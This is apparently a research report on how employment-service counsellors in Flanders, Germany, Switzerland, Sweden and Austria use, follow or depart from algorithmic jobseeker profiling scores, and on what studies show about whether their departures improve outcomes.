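In Flanders, counsellors decide directly who gets support, without first keeping or changing a risk class as the Portuguese counsellors did, so there is usually no override to count when they depart from the score. To find out whether counsellors know more than the score captures, researchers have to look at whom the counsellors choose and how quickly those people find work.

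The Flemish employment service is called VDAB. Brussels has its own service, Actiris, and Wallonia has Le Forem. In the second quarter of 2022, unemployment was 3.1 per cent in Flanders, 8.6 per cent in Wallonia and 12.0 per cent in Brussels, according to *Belgian Flanders*, a report by the French government inspectorate IGAS. Findings about Flemish counsellors may not hold in the other two regions, where more people compete for each vacancy.

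### What the score decides

Desiere, Van Landeghem and Struyven (2018), in *Wat het beleid aanbiedt aan wie* ("What policy offers to whom"), define the Flemish profiling score as a jobseeker's estimated chance of finding work within six months. The average in the population they studied was 52.6 per cent. VDAB was still developing the model when they began their research. They used the score in that research to rank jobseekers and see which programmes reached people with poor prospects.

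VDAB was using the score every day by the time the French inspectors visited in November and December 2022. According to IGAS, the model drew on work histories, which employers report to social security whenever they hire someone or let them go. It also used CVs, job wishes, skills and labour-market data, and it updated the score continuously as people used their personal page on VDAB's website. The score put each new jobseeker in a red, orange or green group. VDAB rang the people furthest from work first, to complete their files and, if necessary, refer them to an office where counsellors and trainers work together. It rang everyone else within six weeks.

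In 2022, the score set the order of contact, and a counsellor decided what help the person needed. *Priority to Unemployed Immigrants?* (Cockx, Lechner and Bollens, 2019) describes a similar division of work before the model existed, in which a computer selected whom to invite again and the counsellor judged the need for services. A few people bypassed the score. Jobseekers who could not read or write could register by telephone or at an office, where a member of staff assessed them.

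VDAB has changed its timetable several times, and each change affected how much the score mattered.

| Date | When VDAB reached new jobseekers | Part played by the score |
|---|---|---|
| Until October 2018 | Under-25s within four months, others within twelve | None; age set the deadline |
| From October 2018 | Everyone within six weeks | People at highest risk came first |
| Late 2022 | People furthest from work first, others within six weeks | Colour group set the order of calls |
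| From May 2023 | Jobseekers must ring within 8 days; VDAB rings the rest between days 15 and 28 | Deadlines depend on days since registration |

The score has less effect on timing under the faster timetable. In 2022, a poor score could bring the first call forward by several weeks. Since May 2023, someone who rings VDAB on day five gets an assessment then, whatever their score. If the score still affects the order in which VDAB rings jobseekers who haven't called, it can move a call by 13 days at most.

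### The first telephone call

Departement Werk en Sociale Economie's *De impact van de versnelde inzet op digitalisering van bemiddeling bij VDAB* (2023) ("The impact of the accelerated digitalisation of counselling at VDAB") describes the first call. The consultancy Deloitte carried out the study for the Flemish government. A counsellor on VDAB's free telephone line judges whether the jobseeker is self-reliant, meaning willing and able to look for work without personal guidance. The counsellor considers the person's motivation, any requests for help and their use of VDAB's online tools, such as whether they have published a CV, saved any vacancies and completed the tasks that the website sets automatically.

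People judged self-reliant deal with VDAB online and by telephone. A counsellor rings them every three months and can change the assessment each time. The others get a personal counsellor and a face-to-face appointment. After 112 days of unemployment, VDAB's regional staff start guidance whatever the assessment. The score can bring a call forward, but the telephone assessment matters more because it decides whether someone gets a personal counsellor before then.

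The counsellor can also depart from the checklist. If a jobseeker gives perfect answers about motivation and digital skills but has mental health problems, the counsellor should still arrange personal guidance. Flemish counsellors can act on such information directly, whereas Polish counsellors had to find a listed answer that fitted it or justify a change of profile.

The assessments seem to separate people with better and worse prospects. Of the 12,011 people whom VDAB classed as self-reliant between April and September 2022, 64 per cent were in work three months later, compared with 40 per cent of all jobseekers who registered that year. But the self-reliant group probably had better scores too, so the difference doesn't show that counsellors knew anything that wasn't already reflected in the scores.

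Counsellors and the model also both use jobseekers' activity on the website, but this evidence is limited. VDAB's records contained no completed application tasks for 83 per cent of the jobseekers in Deloitte's data, and none for 75 per cent of those out of work for more than a year. Many of the 83 per cent had found work quickly, and others must have applied for jobs without recording it. Someone who looks for work through friends or by visiting shops can appear inactive both in the model and to the counsellor.

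Caroline Copers, who led the Flemish wing of the trade union ABVV, argued that the algorithm would disadvantage the people who most needed help, because they used computers less. Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reports her criticism. However, these people could be called earlier, because little online activity should raise their estimated risk. The danger is greater when a counsellor interprets their inactivity as a lack of effort, because VDAB also checks whether people on benefits are looking for work and can start sanctions.

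The unions also asked Deloitte whether telephone counsellors were too quick to class people as self-reliant. In its survey of jobseekers, 37 per cent of respondents classed as self-reliant were in the lowest third for digital skills. The share wrongly classed may be lower, because that third included many people who rated their skills fairly well. The study suggests that counsellors may have put more weight on how soon someone could find work than on digital skills. For example, a welder who struggles with the website may need no guidance if welders are in short supply.

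### Workload and room to depart from procedure

VDAB introduced a contact strategy in 2018 to move self-reliant people online and give counsellors more time for everyone else. In June and July 2023, Deloitte surveyed counsellors about how their work had changed since then, and 181 (30 per cent) replied. The percentages below combine the two highest ratings on a five-point scale.

| Counsellors' rating | Before 2018 | Since 2018 |
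|---|---|---|
| Support strongly tailored to each person | 37% | 50% |
| Many good-quality contacts with jobseekers | 79% | 69% |
| Good availability for office appointments | 87% | 53% |

Counsellors thought support had become better suited to each person, partly because the telephone line was quicker to send them people who needed help. But they also reported fewer good contacts and a less efficient process. If the strategy had freed as much time as VDAB hoped, the number of good contacts should have risen.

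Counsellors rated the years before 2018 from memory, and only those who already worked at VDAB could do so. Newer staff affected the later ratings but don't explain the pattern. Among the longer-serving counsellors alone, the average rating for tailored support rose by 7.9 per cent and the rating for good contacts fell by 3.5 per cent.

Deloitte also held a group interview with four counsellors, who wanted VDAB to be warmer and less procedural. They said part of the decline in good contacts had nothing to do with the strategy. For instance, they were seeing more people who were far from the labour market. Their complaints suggest that procedure limited their discretion in practice, but four people are too few to show how widely their colleagues agreed. The survey ratings cover the contact strategy as a whole, so we can't tell from them whether counsellors trusted the score.

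VDAB had roughly 44 jobseekers per employee at the end of 2021, based on IGAS's figures of 4,500 full-time-equivalent staff and about 197,000 jobseekers. That is close to the Polish figure of 48 for 2022. Both figures count all staff, and VDAB employs many trainers, so each Flemish counsellor must have had more than 44 jobseekers. The number of jobseekers has since grown. VDAB counted 229,988 people without work in January 2026, 7 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Belga News Agency's *Nearly 44,000 Flemish job seekers risk losing benefits* (2026).

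### Three routes into counselling

Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024) provide the most direct evidence on how the score and the counsellors compare. They studied how Flemish jobseekers came to receive job-search counselling. The algorithm or a counsellor could select a jobseeker, or the jobseeker could ask for counselling. The code published with the paper covers 2020 to 2023. That period includes the faster timetable of May 2023 and the pandemic, when VDAB moved many conversations from the office to the telephone.

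The algorithm's small share of the assignments doesn't mean that counsellors usually rejected its advice. The score may mainly decide whom VDAB rings first, while the counsellor who makes the call decides whether to refer the person. If the model puts Ewa, the invented shop worker, in the red group, VDAB rings her in the first week. If the counsellor then finds that she needs help and refers her, the counsellor has selected her, even though the score brought the call forward. The algorithm has even less influence when people ring VDAB before it rings them.

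This explanation fits the procedure, though other practical problems may also have kept the share small. It also makes the figure hard to compare with Polish override rates, which measure changes to a class the software proposed.

The small share of people assigned by the algorithm also limits what researchers can learn. In an abstract for the American Economic Association's January 2024 conference session *Job Search and Long-Term Unemployment*, Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn reported that employment and income histories, together with job-search data, predicted long-term unemployment well. They also said they would use the variation created by the algorithm to measure the effect of counsellors. An algorithm may treat two nearly identical people differently when their scores fall just on either side of a cutoff, which lets researchers compare their outcomes. The published paper's abstract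 does not mention this plan, and the algorithm may have assigned too few people for such comparisons.

### Equal scores, different prospects

Ernst and colleagues also conclude that counsellors appear to have valuable private information about jobseekers' prospects, beyond what the risk score captures. Suppose the model gives Ewa and Marc, another invented jobseeker, the same 50 per cent chance of finding work within six months. Ewa's former manager is about to open a shop and has promised her a job there. Marc looks after his father and can work only in the mornings. Their counsellor, who knows this, puts Ewa's chance at 80 per cent and Marc's at 20. The model's estimate may be accurate for people with their records as a group, but only the counsellor has the information to tell Ewa and Marc apart.

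Researchers cannot observe what a counsellor has heard, but they can look for its effects in a larger group. Suppose 100 people have a score of 50 per cent, but half really have a 70 per cent chance of finding work and the other half have a 30 per cent chance. A counsellor chooses 20 for support. If she knows nothing beyond the score, she will choose, on average, ten from each half. If she can partly tell them apart, she might choose 16 people with poor prospects and four with good ones. Without any support, 38 per cent of those 20 would find work, compared with 53 per cent of the other 80.

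That 15-point difference is the mark of private information, but counselling can hide it. Let $Y$ be 1 if a person finds work and $Y_0$ be 1 if they would have found it without counselling. Let $s$ be the score, let $D$ be 1 if the counsellor chose the person, and let $\tau$ be the average effect of counselling on those she chose. The difference that researchers observe is then

$$P(Y=1 \mid s, D=1) - P(Y=1 \mid s, D=0) = \tau + \big[P(Y_0=1 \mid s, D=1) - P(Y_0=1 \mid s, D=0)\big]$$

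The part in brackets is −15 points in the example. If counselling raises people's chances by 10 points, the observed difference shrinks to −5, and a counsellor who knows a lot appears to know little. If counselling delays work, perhaps because people stop applying while they attend a course, the difference widens and she appears to know more than she does.

Comparing jobseekers who entered counselling by different routes helps with this problem. People chosen by a counsellor and people chosen by the algorithm both receive counselling, so its effect largely cancels out if it works equally well for both groups. The comparison is imprecise when the algorithm selects few people. Outcomes for jobseekers who ask for counselling are harder to interpret, because these jobseekers also know things about themselves that the model's data don't include. They may ask because their search is going badly,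 or because they are unusually determined to find work.

Timing can also make a counsellor look better informed than she is. Suppose that, in the example, three months have passed and work has been found by 25 of the 50 people with good prospects and eight of the 50 with poor prospects. Of the 67 who remain, 63 per cent have poor prospects, so a counsellor who picked among them at random would choose mostly people with poor prospects. A fair test therefore has to compare people who had been out of work for the same length of time and use scores from the same date.

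If counsellors do have private information, some of it may be private only because VDAB doesn't record it. A question about caring duties on the registration form would add part of what the counsellor knows about Marc to the model, but a promise from a former manager would be harder to turn into a variable.

The finding is compatible with the Portuguese trial, in which counsellors often made high-risk classifications less accurate by changing them. Reversing a prediction helps only if the prediction is more likely wrong than right, but a counsellor choosing among people with equal scores only has to do better than chance to be useful.

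### How counsellors chose when no score decided

Interviews about a youth programme show what counsellors looked for when they chose participants themselves. Schalembier interviewed seven VDAB counsellors for *Nota bij impactevaluatie oproep werkinleving bij jongeren (WIJ!)* ("Note on the impact evaluation of work experience for young people"), published in December 2022. All had referred people to WIJ, which offered intensive guidance to young people who were not in work, education or training. Most participants were under 26 and had a low or medium level of education.

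All seven counsellors considered whether young people could already look for work alone. One asked people to bring proof of their applications to the first meeting, and brought up the WIJ programme if they had neither proof nor a CV. She did not suggest it to people who applied for jobs every day unless they still had not found work after about six months. Counsellors also considered work experience, and one said she learned a lot from how fully people had completed their online profile.

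The model could use some of this information, such as work history and the online profile. The quality of an application letter or the way someone responded to a suggestion would be harder to include. These details could plausibly give counsellors information that the model lacks, although the interviews don't test whether that information predicted who found work.

Referrals also depended on things that had little to do with the jobseeker. One counsellor said that a colleague made 90 per cent of the referrals to WIJ, and another said he sent more people to outside providers each year than anyone else in his team. Some counsellors trusted a provider less after bad experiences. One who had worked in a smaller town tended to guide young people there herself, because the programme was an hour and a quarter away by bus. Young people with the same prospects could therefore get different help depending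 on their counsellor or where they lived.

The supply of places mattered too. Most of the seven counsellors never ran short of places, and VDAB sometimes reminded them that some were still open. One said that VDAB checked every month how many people they had referred, but he insisted that this had never decided a case for him. Another, in a large city, often found no places and waited. A risk score would not have removed these differences unless VDAB had also changed how it filled places.

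It was also not always clear whether the jobseeker or the counsellor had chosen a referral. Some young people asked for intensive guidance. Others had to join WIJ or risk a negative evaluation from the counsellor who had suggested it. "Well, they have to do something, right?" she said. She gave people who preferred to search alone another month to produce more proof of applications. Administrative data might record such a referral as the jobseeker's request or the counsellor's choice, but neither label would describe it well.

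Six of the seven counsellors thought WIJ worked well, but an evaluation by the European Commission's Centre for Research on Impact Evaluation had found that participants were less likely to be in work afterwards than similar young people who had not taken part. Schalembier suspected that the two groups were less similar than they looked, because the evaluation lacked data on most of what counsellors considered. When he repeated the analysis with the comparison pool limited to young people who had been in other programmes run by outside providers, which reduced it from 132,160 to 25,315, the difference in employment almost disappeared.

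This fits the idea that counsellors used private information, of the kind Ernst and colleagues describe, to pick people whose prospects were worse than their records suggested. But the new comparison shows only that WIJ did about as well as the other programmes, which would also be true if they had all reduced people's chances of work by equal amounts.

Even a counsellor who is right about people's prospects may not know whom a programme will help. Cockx and colleagues found that the effects of three Flemish training programmes varied substantially between participants. Ernst lists another study in progress, with Mueller, Spinnewijn, Joost Bollens and Stijn Van De Velde, called "Risk or Responsiveness?", which is the choice VDAB faces. Marc's counsellor may be right that he will struggle to find a job, but job-search counselling will do little for him if he needs someone to look after his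 father in the afternoons.

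## Whether departures from the score improve decisions

A counsellor can improve on a score by predicting more accurately than the model who will find work, or by judging better whom a programme would help. Researchers can test the first by comparing how often her forecasts and the model's come true. To test the second, they need to check whether her choices lead to more jobs than following the score would, since she may choose better even if her forecasts are no better.

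Suppose an office has one place on a course and two candidates. Anna has a 30 per cent chance of finding work without the course and 32 per cent with it. Erik has a 50 per cent chance without it and 65 per cent with it. A ranking by risk gives Anna the place because she is correctly rated as more likely to stay unemployed. A counsellor who picks Erik adds 0.15 expected jobs instead of 0.02, but leaves Anna, who is in greater need, without help.

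Whether that is an improvement depends on what the employment service wants. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, a study of Swedish counsellors, writes the value of placing someone in a programme as

$$\alpha(1 - y_0) + (1 - \alpha)\gamma$$

where $y_0$ is the person's chance of finding work without the programme, $\gamma$ is how much the programme raises it, and $\alpha$ is the weight on need. In the example, Erik should get the place if $\alpha$ is below about 0.39, and Anna if it is higher. Rambjer proves that a ranking by risk serves both aims, however many places there are, only if $\gamma$ falls steadily as $y_0$ rises. Earlier studies suggest that people at higher risk gain more on average, but there are bound to be exceptions like Anna and Erik.

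### The missing outcome

If Erik takes the course and Anna searches for work alone, nobody can observe how he would have fared without it or what it would have done for her. An employment service's records therefore show how people fare without a programme only for those whom counsellors left to search alone, and counsellors did not choose these people at random. Economists call this the selective labels problem.

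Simply comparing outcomes can make a good counsellor look bad. If she sends the people with the worst prospects on courses, they may find fewer jobs than everyone else even when the courses help.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by using random assignment. In the Fribourg pilot, it determined whether the counsellor saw a prediction, and in Sweden, which counsellor a jobseeker met. A German study had no random assignment, but it collected forecasts for the same jobseekers from counsellors, the jobseekers themselves and a model.

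### Who forecasts best

*Predicting Re-Employment* (Van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2023) followed 1,158 people over 25 who became unemployed in five German regions between August 2012 and January 2013. At the first meeting, which lasted about 50 minutes on average, the counsellor recorded whether she expected the person to find work within six months. Four to six weeks into unemployment, interviewers from an independent company asked the jobseekers for their own estimate. A random forest trained on people who had become unemployed a year earlier produced a third forecast.

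| Forecast by | Share expected to find work | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 67% | 64.7% |
| Jobseekers | Almost 80% | 63.0% |
| Counsellors | 53% | 59.7% |

Fifty-three per cent of the jobseekers found work. Counsellors predicted the total correctly but were often wrong about who would find work, while jobseekers were far too optimistic. The differences in accuracy between the forecasts were not statistically significant, and none was very good. Predicting a job for everybody would have been right 53 per cent of the time.

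Combining the forecasts helped a little. The best rule predicted a job only if both the random forest and the jobseeker did, and it was right in 66.2 per cent of cases. The counsellor's opinion never changed that rule's prediction, though it did contain some extra information. Adding it to the random forest's forecast raised the share of variation explained from 8.4 to 10.2 per cent, but adding the jobseeker's forecast instead raised it to 13.0. The sample was too small for the researchers to test the combined rule on new people, so its real advantage may be smaller. The revised summary in the 2024 edition of *Predicting re-employment*, by Van den Berg and colleagues, also ranks counsellors' contribution below that of jobseekers.

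The comparison is somewhat unfair to the counsellors because jobseekers gave their estimates after several weeks of searching, when they might already have had an interview or several rejections. Rambjer also objects that the study does not account for the effect of counsellors' decisions on the outcome. The same effect makes the accuracy gap in Portugal harder to interpret.

### What a prediction did to counsellors' work

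*Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports an experiment in Fribourg that tested what happens when counsellors see a forecast. It covered 3,183 people who registered between October 2013 and February 2014. Counsellors first estimated how long each person would be unemployed, then saw the model's prediction in a randomly chosen half of cases. Each of the 86 counsellors had some jobseekers with a prediction and some without, so differences between counsellors cannot explain the results.

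The model's predictions were poor. When its predictions for two people differed by 100 days, their actual durations differed by only about 4 days on average, compared with 33 days when the counsellors' estimates differed by that much. Both underestimated durations, the counsellors by 82 days on average and the model by 65. About 60 per cent of the model's predictions were correctly above or below the counsellor's estimate, partly because the model usually predicted longer durations and the counsellors' estimates were usually too short.

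Counsellors revised their expectations only modestly. They gave a second estimate about three months after the first, though only 37 per cent of cases have both. Where the model had predicted at most 90 days, counsellors who had seen the prediction lowered their estimate by about 24 days more than those who had not. For longer predictions, the difference was 6 days or less. Counsellors had also learned a lot from the job search by the second estimate, which would have hidden some of the prediction's early influence.

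Counsellors' actions changed more clearly. The canton introduced the predictions so that counsellors would give early support to people at risk of long-term unemployment, but counsellors instead met sooner with people who were predicted to be unemployed for a short time. The share who had a second meeting within 30 days rose by about 6 percentage points in this group and hardly changed in the others. Programme places, sanctions and the number of applications that counsellors required stayed much the same.

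Among people with short predictions, access to the prediction also raised the share who left unemployment for a job within three months by about 6.6 percentage points, with no sign of lower earnings or more repeat unemployment over the next two years. The extra meetings may have caused this, but the experiment randomised access to predictions, not the number of meetings, so the counsellor may have done something else differently. Across all jobseekers, the effect on finding work within three months was 1.5 percentage points and not statistically significant.

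Arni and Körtner think counsellors were protecting their reputations. When someone with a short prediction stays unemployed for months, a supervisor who knows the prediction may blame the counsellor. In their model, the supervisor accepts a duration of up to $\kappa p$, where $p$ is the prediction and $\kappa$ is a fixed allowance. A counsellor who expects a duration of $b$ days must then shorten it by at least the fraction

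$$1 - \frac{\kappa p}{b}$$

Suppose the prediction is 60 days and $\kappa$ is 1.2, so the supervisor accepts 72 days. A counsellor who expects 80 days needs to shorten the search by 10 per cent, which an extra meeting might achieve. One who expects 200 days would have to shorten it by 64 per cent, and may not try. This fits the finding that the response was largest when the prediction and the counsellor's own estimate were both at most 90 days. In those cases, seeing the prediction raised the share of jobseekers with an early second meeting by about 13 percentage points.

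The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the researchers did not observe what supervisors did with the predictions. Counsellors might also have taken a prediction of short unemployment as a sign that an early meeting would help. A general preference for easy cases is a less likely explanation, since counsellors who were not given a prediction did not hold more early meetings with the people they expected, in their own judgment, to find work quickly.

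### When Swedish counsellors departed from the recommendation

In Sweden, the employment service's model used 26 variables to estimate a jobseeker's chance of finding work within six months. Counsellors saw which of three options the model recommended, but not the score, and could follow or reject the recommendation. The options were independent search, job-search assistance from a private company, and intensive support such as training or language courses.

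Rambjer examines 130,705 decisions made in 2022 by 892 counsellors at the service's central offices. Counsellors departed from the recommendation in 13.5 per cent of cases, counting only the choice between independent search and any programme. They placed 9 per cent of the jobseekers recommended for independent search in a programme, and chose independent search for more than half of those recommended for a programme. Overall, they placed about 13 per cent of jobseekers in programmes, compared with the 9 per cent the model recommended.

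These figures measure something broader than recorded overrides. The data don't include the counsellor's decision, so Rambjer inferred most decisions from whether the person started a programme within three months. If a counsellor agreed to a course but the person found a job before it started, the case could therefore count as a departure.

Counsellors departed from the recommendation most often when a person's score was close to the cutoff between independent search and a programme. The recommendation changed abruptly at the cutoff, but the share of people whom counsellors left to search alone changed only gradually. Counsellors therefore treated people just above and just below the cutoff much alike, even though they could not see the scores. In these borderline cases, at least, the recommendation appears to have had little influence.

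#### Who was at risk

Jobseekers booked a meeting time online without knowing which counsellor they would get, and the service assigned meetings to counsellors in no systematic way. Different counsellors therefore saw similar groups of jobseekers. Private companies provided the job-search help and a separate unit monitored applications, so counsellors affected outcomes mainly by choosing the type of support.

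Rambjer first asks whether counsellors were better than the model at identifying people who could manage alone. If they were, more of the people they left to search alone should have found work. To estimate how the model's choices would have turned out, she takes everyone above a given score, all of whom the model would leave to search alone, and compares counsellors who left different shares of them to do so. In an invented example, 60 per cent find work when counsellors leave 80 per cent of the group to search alone, and 58 per cent when they leave 90 per cent. Extending this trend in a straight line suggests that 56 per cent would find work if everyone in the group searched alone. The method requires no assumption about how well the programmes work, but it does assume that the trend stays linear up to 100 per cent.

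The people counsellors left to search alone were 1.3 percentage points less likely to find full-time work within six months than the same share of people chosen by the model's ranking. Only a fifth of counsellors did better than the model, although about 71 per cent did better than random choice. The model itself was fairly weak. By the service's own figures, it classified 68 per cent of outcomes correctly, against 57 per cent for random classification.

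The service also made its own model worse by requiring a higher score for independent search from people who had been unemployed longer. This moved programme places away from newly unemployed people at high risk. If the required score had not risen with time unemployed, the ranking would have outperformed the counsellors by 2.2 points instead of 1.3.

#### Who found work

Counsellors could rank jobseekers by risk less accurately than the score does and still make better decisions, if they chose people like Erik, who would benefit most. Rambjer tests this by comparing jobseekers whose counsellors often departed from the recommendation for other people with jobseekers whose counsellors rarely did. Counsellors were assigned effectively at random, so any difference in employment should reflect the departures.

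Counsellors departed from the recommendation in 13.5 per cent of cases on average. The share of people in full-time work within six months was 1.4 percentage points lower than if counsellors had followed every recommendation, which equals a drop of about 10 percentage points among the cases with a departure. At twelve months the estimated drop was about half as large and not statistically significant, but total earnings were still around 3 per cent lower.

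Programmes can delay work at first, and counsellors used them more than the model recommended. This could explain some of the early loss, but probably not most of it. The estimated loss fell only slightly when Rambjer left out people who were still in a programme after six months, and most of the loss came from which people counsellors chose rather than how many. The benefits of a long training course may take more than a year to appear, though, and the data do not cover a long enough period to show them.

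Counsellors had to record a reason when they rejected a recommendation of job-search assistance, and these reasons are more informative than the average. The table compares the people they then left to search alone with all jobseekers, an estimated 55.6 per cent of whom would have found full-time work within six months on their own.

| Recorded reason | Cases | Share who found work, compared with 55.6% |
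|---|---|---|
| Already working somewhat, or about to start a job | 1,164 | 23.5 points higher |
| Counsellor expected the person to find work | 502 | 6.8 points higher |
| Already getting help from an organisation run by employers and unions | 295 | 16.5 points lower |
| On the board of a company | 448 | 17.5 points lower |
| Jobseeker declined the help | 195 | 32.0 points lower |

Counsellors were right more often than chance when they said someone had good prospects. But many departures from the score weren't based on a forecast. The service's guidelines excluded people who sat on a company board or already had help from elsewhere, so a counsellor who applied this rule could look like a bad forecaster. When jobseekers declined help, counsellors could have insisted and referred them for a possible sanction. The jobseekers they left alone did very badly, but this doesn't show that job-search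 assistance would have helped them.

The departures also changed which groups got support. The model recommended programmes for 16.1 per cent of immigrants and 6.6 per cent of people born in Sweden, a wider gap than their job prospects justified. Counsellors gave programmes to 15.3 per cent of immigrants and 12.7 per cent of natives, narrowing the gap almost entirely by supporting more natives. At the average rate, departures lowered natives' employment within six months by about 1.6 percentage points. The estimated loss for immigrants was 0.9 points, but it is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a loss as large as that of natives, so the evidence does not support Rambjer's conclusion that immigrants were unaffected.

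### Recommendations they could not easily reject

Swedish counsellors had less freedom over job-search assistance, called Prepare and Match, than over the other options. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* analyses the letters that explained these decisions to jobseekers. The employment service refused the assistance to people who were too near to the job market or too far from it, and it moved these limits to suit its budget and targets.

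A counsellor who disagreed with a refusal had to contact a special working group. In interviews for a 2021 evaluation by Bennmarker and colleagues, some counsellors said they were reluctant to do this because the group rarely agreed to exceptions. Rambjer's data for 2022 fit that account, since counsellors placed nobody in job-search assistance in any of the more than 124,000 decisions where the model recommended something else.

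Counsellors could still leave someone to search alone, and they usually did so for people with the lowest scores. The model recommended intensive support for 5,477 of these people, but 4,034 started no programme within three months. Some may have found a job first or been waiting for a place. But a counsellor who thought a weak candidate needed ordinary coaching rather than a language course had no easy way to arrange it.

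The counsellor also had to sign a letter whose reasons she might not agree with. The software wrote it, and the service told counsellors not to change the explanation. Suppose a 50-year-old lost his job two weeks ago, and the model greatly lowers his estimated chances of finding work because of his age. He may still count as too near to the job market because his unemployment is so recent. The letter could then list his age among the reasons, although it counted against that conclusion. Counsellors had similar trouble with the lists of factors they received themselves. One told the evaluators that "one cannot really understand what tilts the scale" after a refusal.

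Counsellors who learned something new in the meeting could sometimes change the recommendation without rejecting it, by correcting the data and running the model again. About 5 per cent of first-meeting profilings changed the recommendation. This resembles the Polish practice of changing an answer, though here the service expected it. In April 2023 the service introduced a more accurate model and let counsellors override any recommendation without approval. Rambjer's results come from before that change, so they do not show whether the wider freedom improved decisions.

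### Why the findings differ

| Study | What counsellors saw | What they could change | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | No forecast from the model | Nothing in the model's forecast; they recorded their own | Whether each forecast of work within six months came true |
| Fribourg | Predicted duration, in half of cases | Meetings, programmes, sanctions and application requirements | Counsellors' actions, and how soon people found work |
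| Sweden | Recommended type of support, without the score | Type of support, with approval needed for some choices | Full-time work and earnings within six and twelve months |

The German model forecast slightly better than counsellors, while the Fribourg model did much worse. The difference seems to lie in the models, because counsellors' forecasts explained similar shares of the variation in outcomes, 3.6 per cent in Germany and 3.3 per cent in Fribourg. The German model explained 8.4 per cent and the Fribourg model less than 1 per cent. The two studies measured different outcomes, so the comparison is rough. But the German researchers trained their model on complete records of the previous year's entrants, whereas the Fribourg team had five months of data in which many people were still unemployed, so they had to estimate the missing durations.

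The Swedish results can be consistent with the evidence that Flemish counsellors have private information because, as in Portugal, useful knowledge about some people does not guarantee better choices overall. The Swedish counsellor who heard that someone was about to start a job had information that the model lacked. But she also applied eligibility rules, gave way to people who refused help, and placed others in programmes that did not get them into work sooner. The average combines all of these departures.

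The faster return to work in Fribourg is consistent with the loss in Sweden because the studies tested different things. The Fribourg researchers tested the effect of giving counsellors a prediction while leaving them full discretion. Rambjer tested the effect of departing from a recommendation that every Swedish counsellor saw. A service could therefore benefit from showing counsellors a forecast and still do worse when they reject its recommendations.

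None of the three studies gave counsellors an estimate of how much a programme would help a particular person. An earlier Swiss trial gave some counsellors, but not others, a statistical tool for choosing programmes. According to Rambjer's summary of the 2006 paper by Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, the counsellors mostly did not follow the tool's recommendations, and the trial found no significant difference in employment.

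## Austria's rule that the counsellor decides, and how a court tested it

The Austrian employment service (AMS) planned to let its counsellors change any classification without approval, whereas Swedish counsellors needed approval to reject some of their model's recommendations. The AMS relied mainly on this rule to defend AMAS after the data protection authority banned the system in 2020, and the courts took five years to decide whether that defence was sufficient.

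Nearly all the evidence comes from plans, official answers to inquiries and court rulings. The AMS tested AMAS from November 2018 but doesn't appear to have published how often counsellors changed a classification during the trial.

### The three groups

The idea dates from about 2015. According to Bachberger-Strolz's *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz*, unemployment was then rising faster than the budget for active labour market programmes, which started a debate about how to target the money better. Registered jobseekers increased from just under 250,000 in 2011 to about 350,000 in 2017. The AMS announced its plans in October 2018 and started the trial a month later.

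*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* uses documents published between 2017 and 2019 to reconstruct the support planned for each group. PPC Land, a trade publication on digital marketing, gives another account in its report on the September 2025 court ruling.

| Prospects | Plans in the documents of 2017 to 2019 | Support according to the report on the 2025 ruling |
|---|---|---|
| High | Little programme support, because these people should find work without it | Quick placement in a job |
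| Medium | Most of the spending | Intensive support from the full range of services |
| Low | Cheaper offers, with an outside organisation looking after the jobseeker | 90 to 95 per cent of all measures, but no expensive specialised training |

The two accounts are compatible, although the later one makes the low group sound much better off. If the percentages count types of measure, someone could have access to 19 measures out of 20 and still be denied the only one they wanted. The AMS promised jobseekers under 25 full support whatever their group.

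Suppose Ewa, the invented 52-year-old shop worker, registers in Austria and wants to take a long and expensive nursing course. The model puts her long-term chance of work at 24 per cent, one point below the minimum for the medium group, so she cannot take the course. Her counsellor knows that a local care home will hire her once she qualifies. Under the Austrian rules, the counsellor can move Ewa to the medium group without anyone's approval, which makes the course available to her.

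### What the AMS told counsellors

In a reply to Austria's equal treatment ombud, the president of the AMS acknowledged that the system had weaknesses and said counsellors should correct them. Counsellors were to consider a jobseeker's soft skills, commitment and social contacts, which the model did not measure. They also had to tell the jobseeker which factors had most influenced the classification.

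Even the information the model included was often crude. It had only three categories for education: compulsory schooling, an apprenticeship and a school-leaving diploma. An engineer with a university degree could therefore count the same as someone who had left school at 18, and it was up to the counsellor to account for the difference.

PPC Land reports that counsellors received a computer-generated explanation of each classification. If they doubted it, they could ask a designated AMAS representative in their regional office to check whether it was plausible.

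The AMS also had to keep the software from overwriting counsellors' changes, because the model recalculated each person's chances up to twelve times: at registration, every three months for two years, and again after 30, 36 and 48 months. Without this protection, Ewa's counsellor could have moved her to the medium group in January and found her back in the low group in April. According to PPC Land, the court found that AMAS could not overwrite a counsellor's correction.

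Much of this guidance came late. Synthesis, the company that developed the model, did not explain how counsellors would use the results in its first concept paper, from October 2018. It first called the calculation a "second opinion" in a May 2019 paper, after public bodies had started asking questions. In December 2019, a year into the trial, the AMS was still working out the central rules for national use. Counsellors in the early months of the trial may therefore have had much less guidance than the courts later read about.

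### How a second opinion could become the first

*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* argues that the AMS was asking counsellors both to save time and to correct the model, and that these demands were incompatible. The labour ministry wanted AMAS to save money and staff time, and expected good counselling "even with reduced consumption of resources". But correcting the model took time, because counsellors had to explain the result, listen to the jobseeker's objections, look for facts the model had missed and give reasons for any change. If the AMS made its savings by shortening interviews, counsellors would have less time for the corrections that were supposed to make the system safe.

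The way the AMS promoted the model could also have discouraged counsellors from changing its results. The AMS described the predictions as objective and told Jungle World, a German weekly, that their 85 per cent accuracy was the highest of any such system in the EU. A spokeswoman said in the same article that counsellors made the final decision, but a counsellor who believed the accuracy claim would have needed some confidence to overrule the model.

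The Austrian Ombudsman Board, which examines complaints about public administration, reported that counsellors' own assessments had tended to be more negative than the model's. Defenders of AMAS cited this as evidence that the software was less prejudiced than counsellors. The researchers suggest that counsellors may instead have been more cautious, because they considered how vulnerable a person would be if the optimistic forecast turned out wrong. Either way, counsellors' assessments tended to differ from the model's, so if they rarely changed a classification once AMAS was in use, the software had probably altered many of their decisions.

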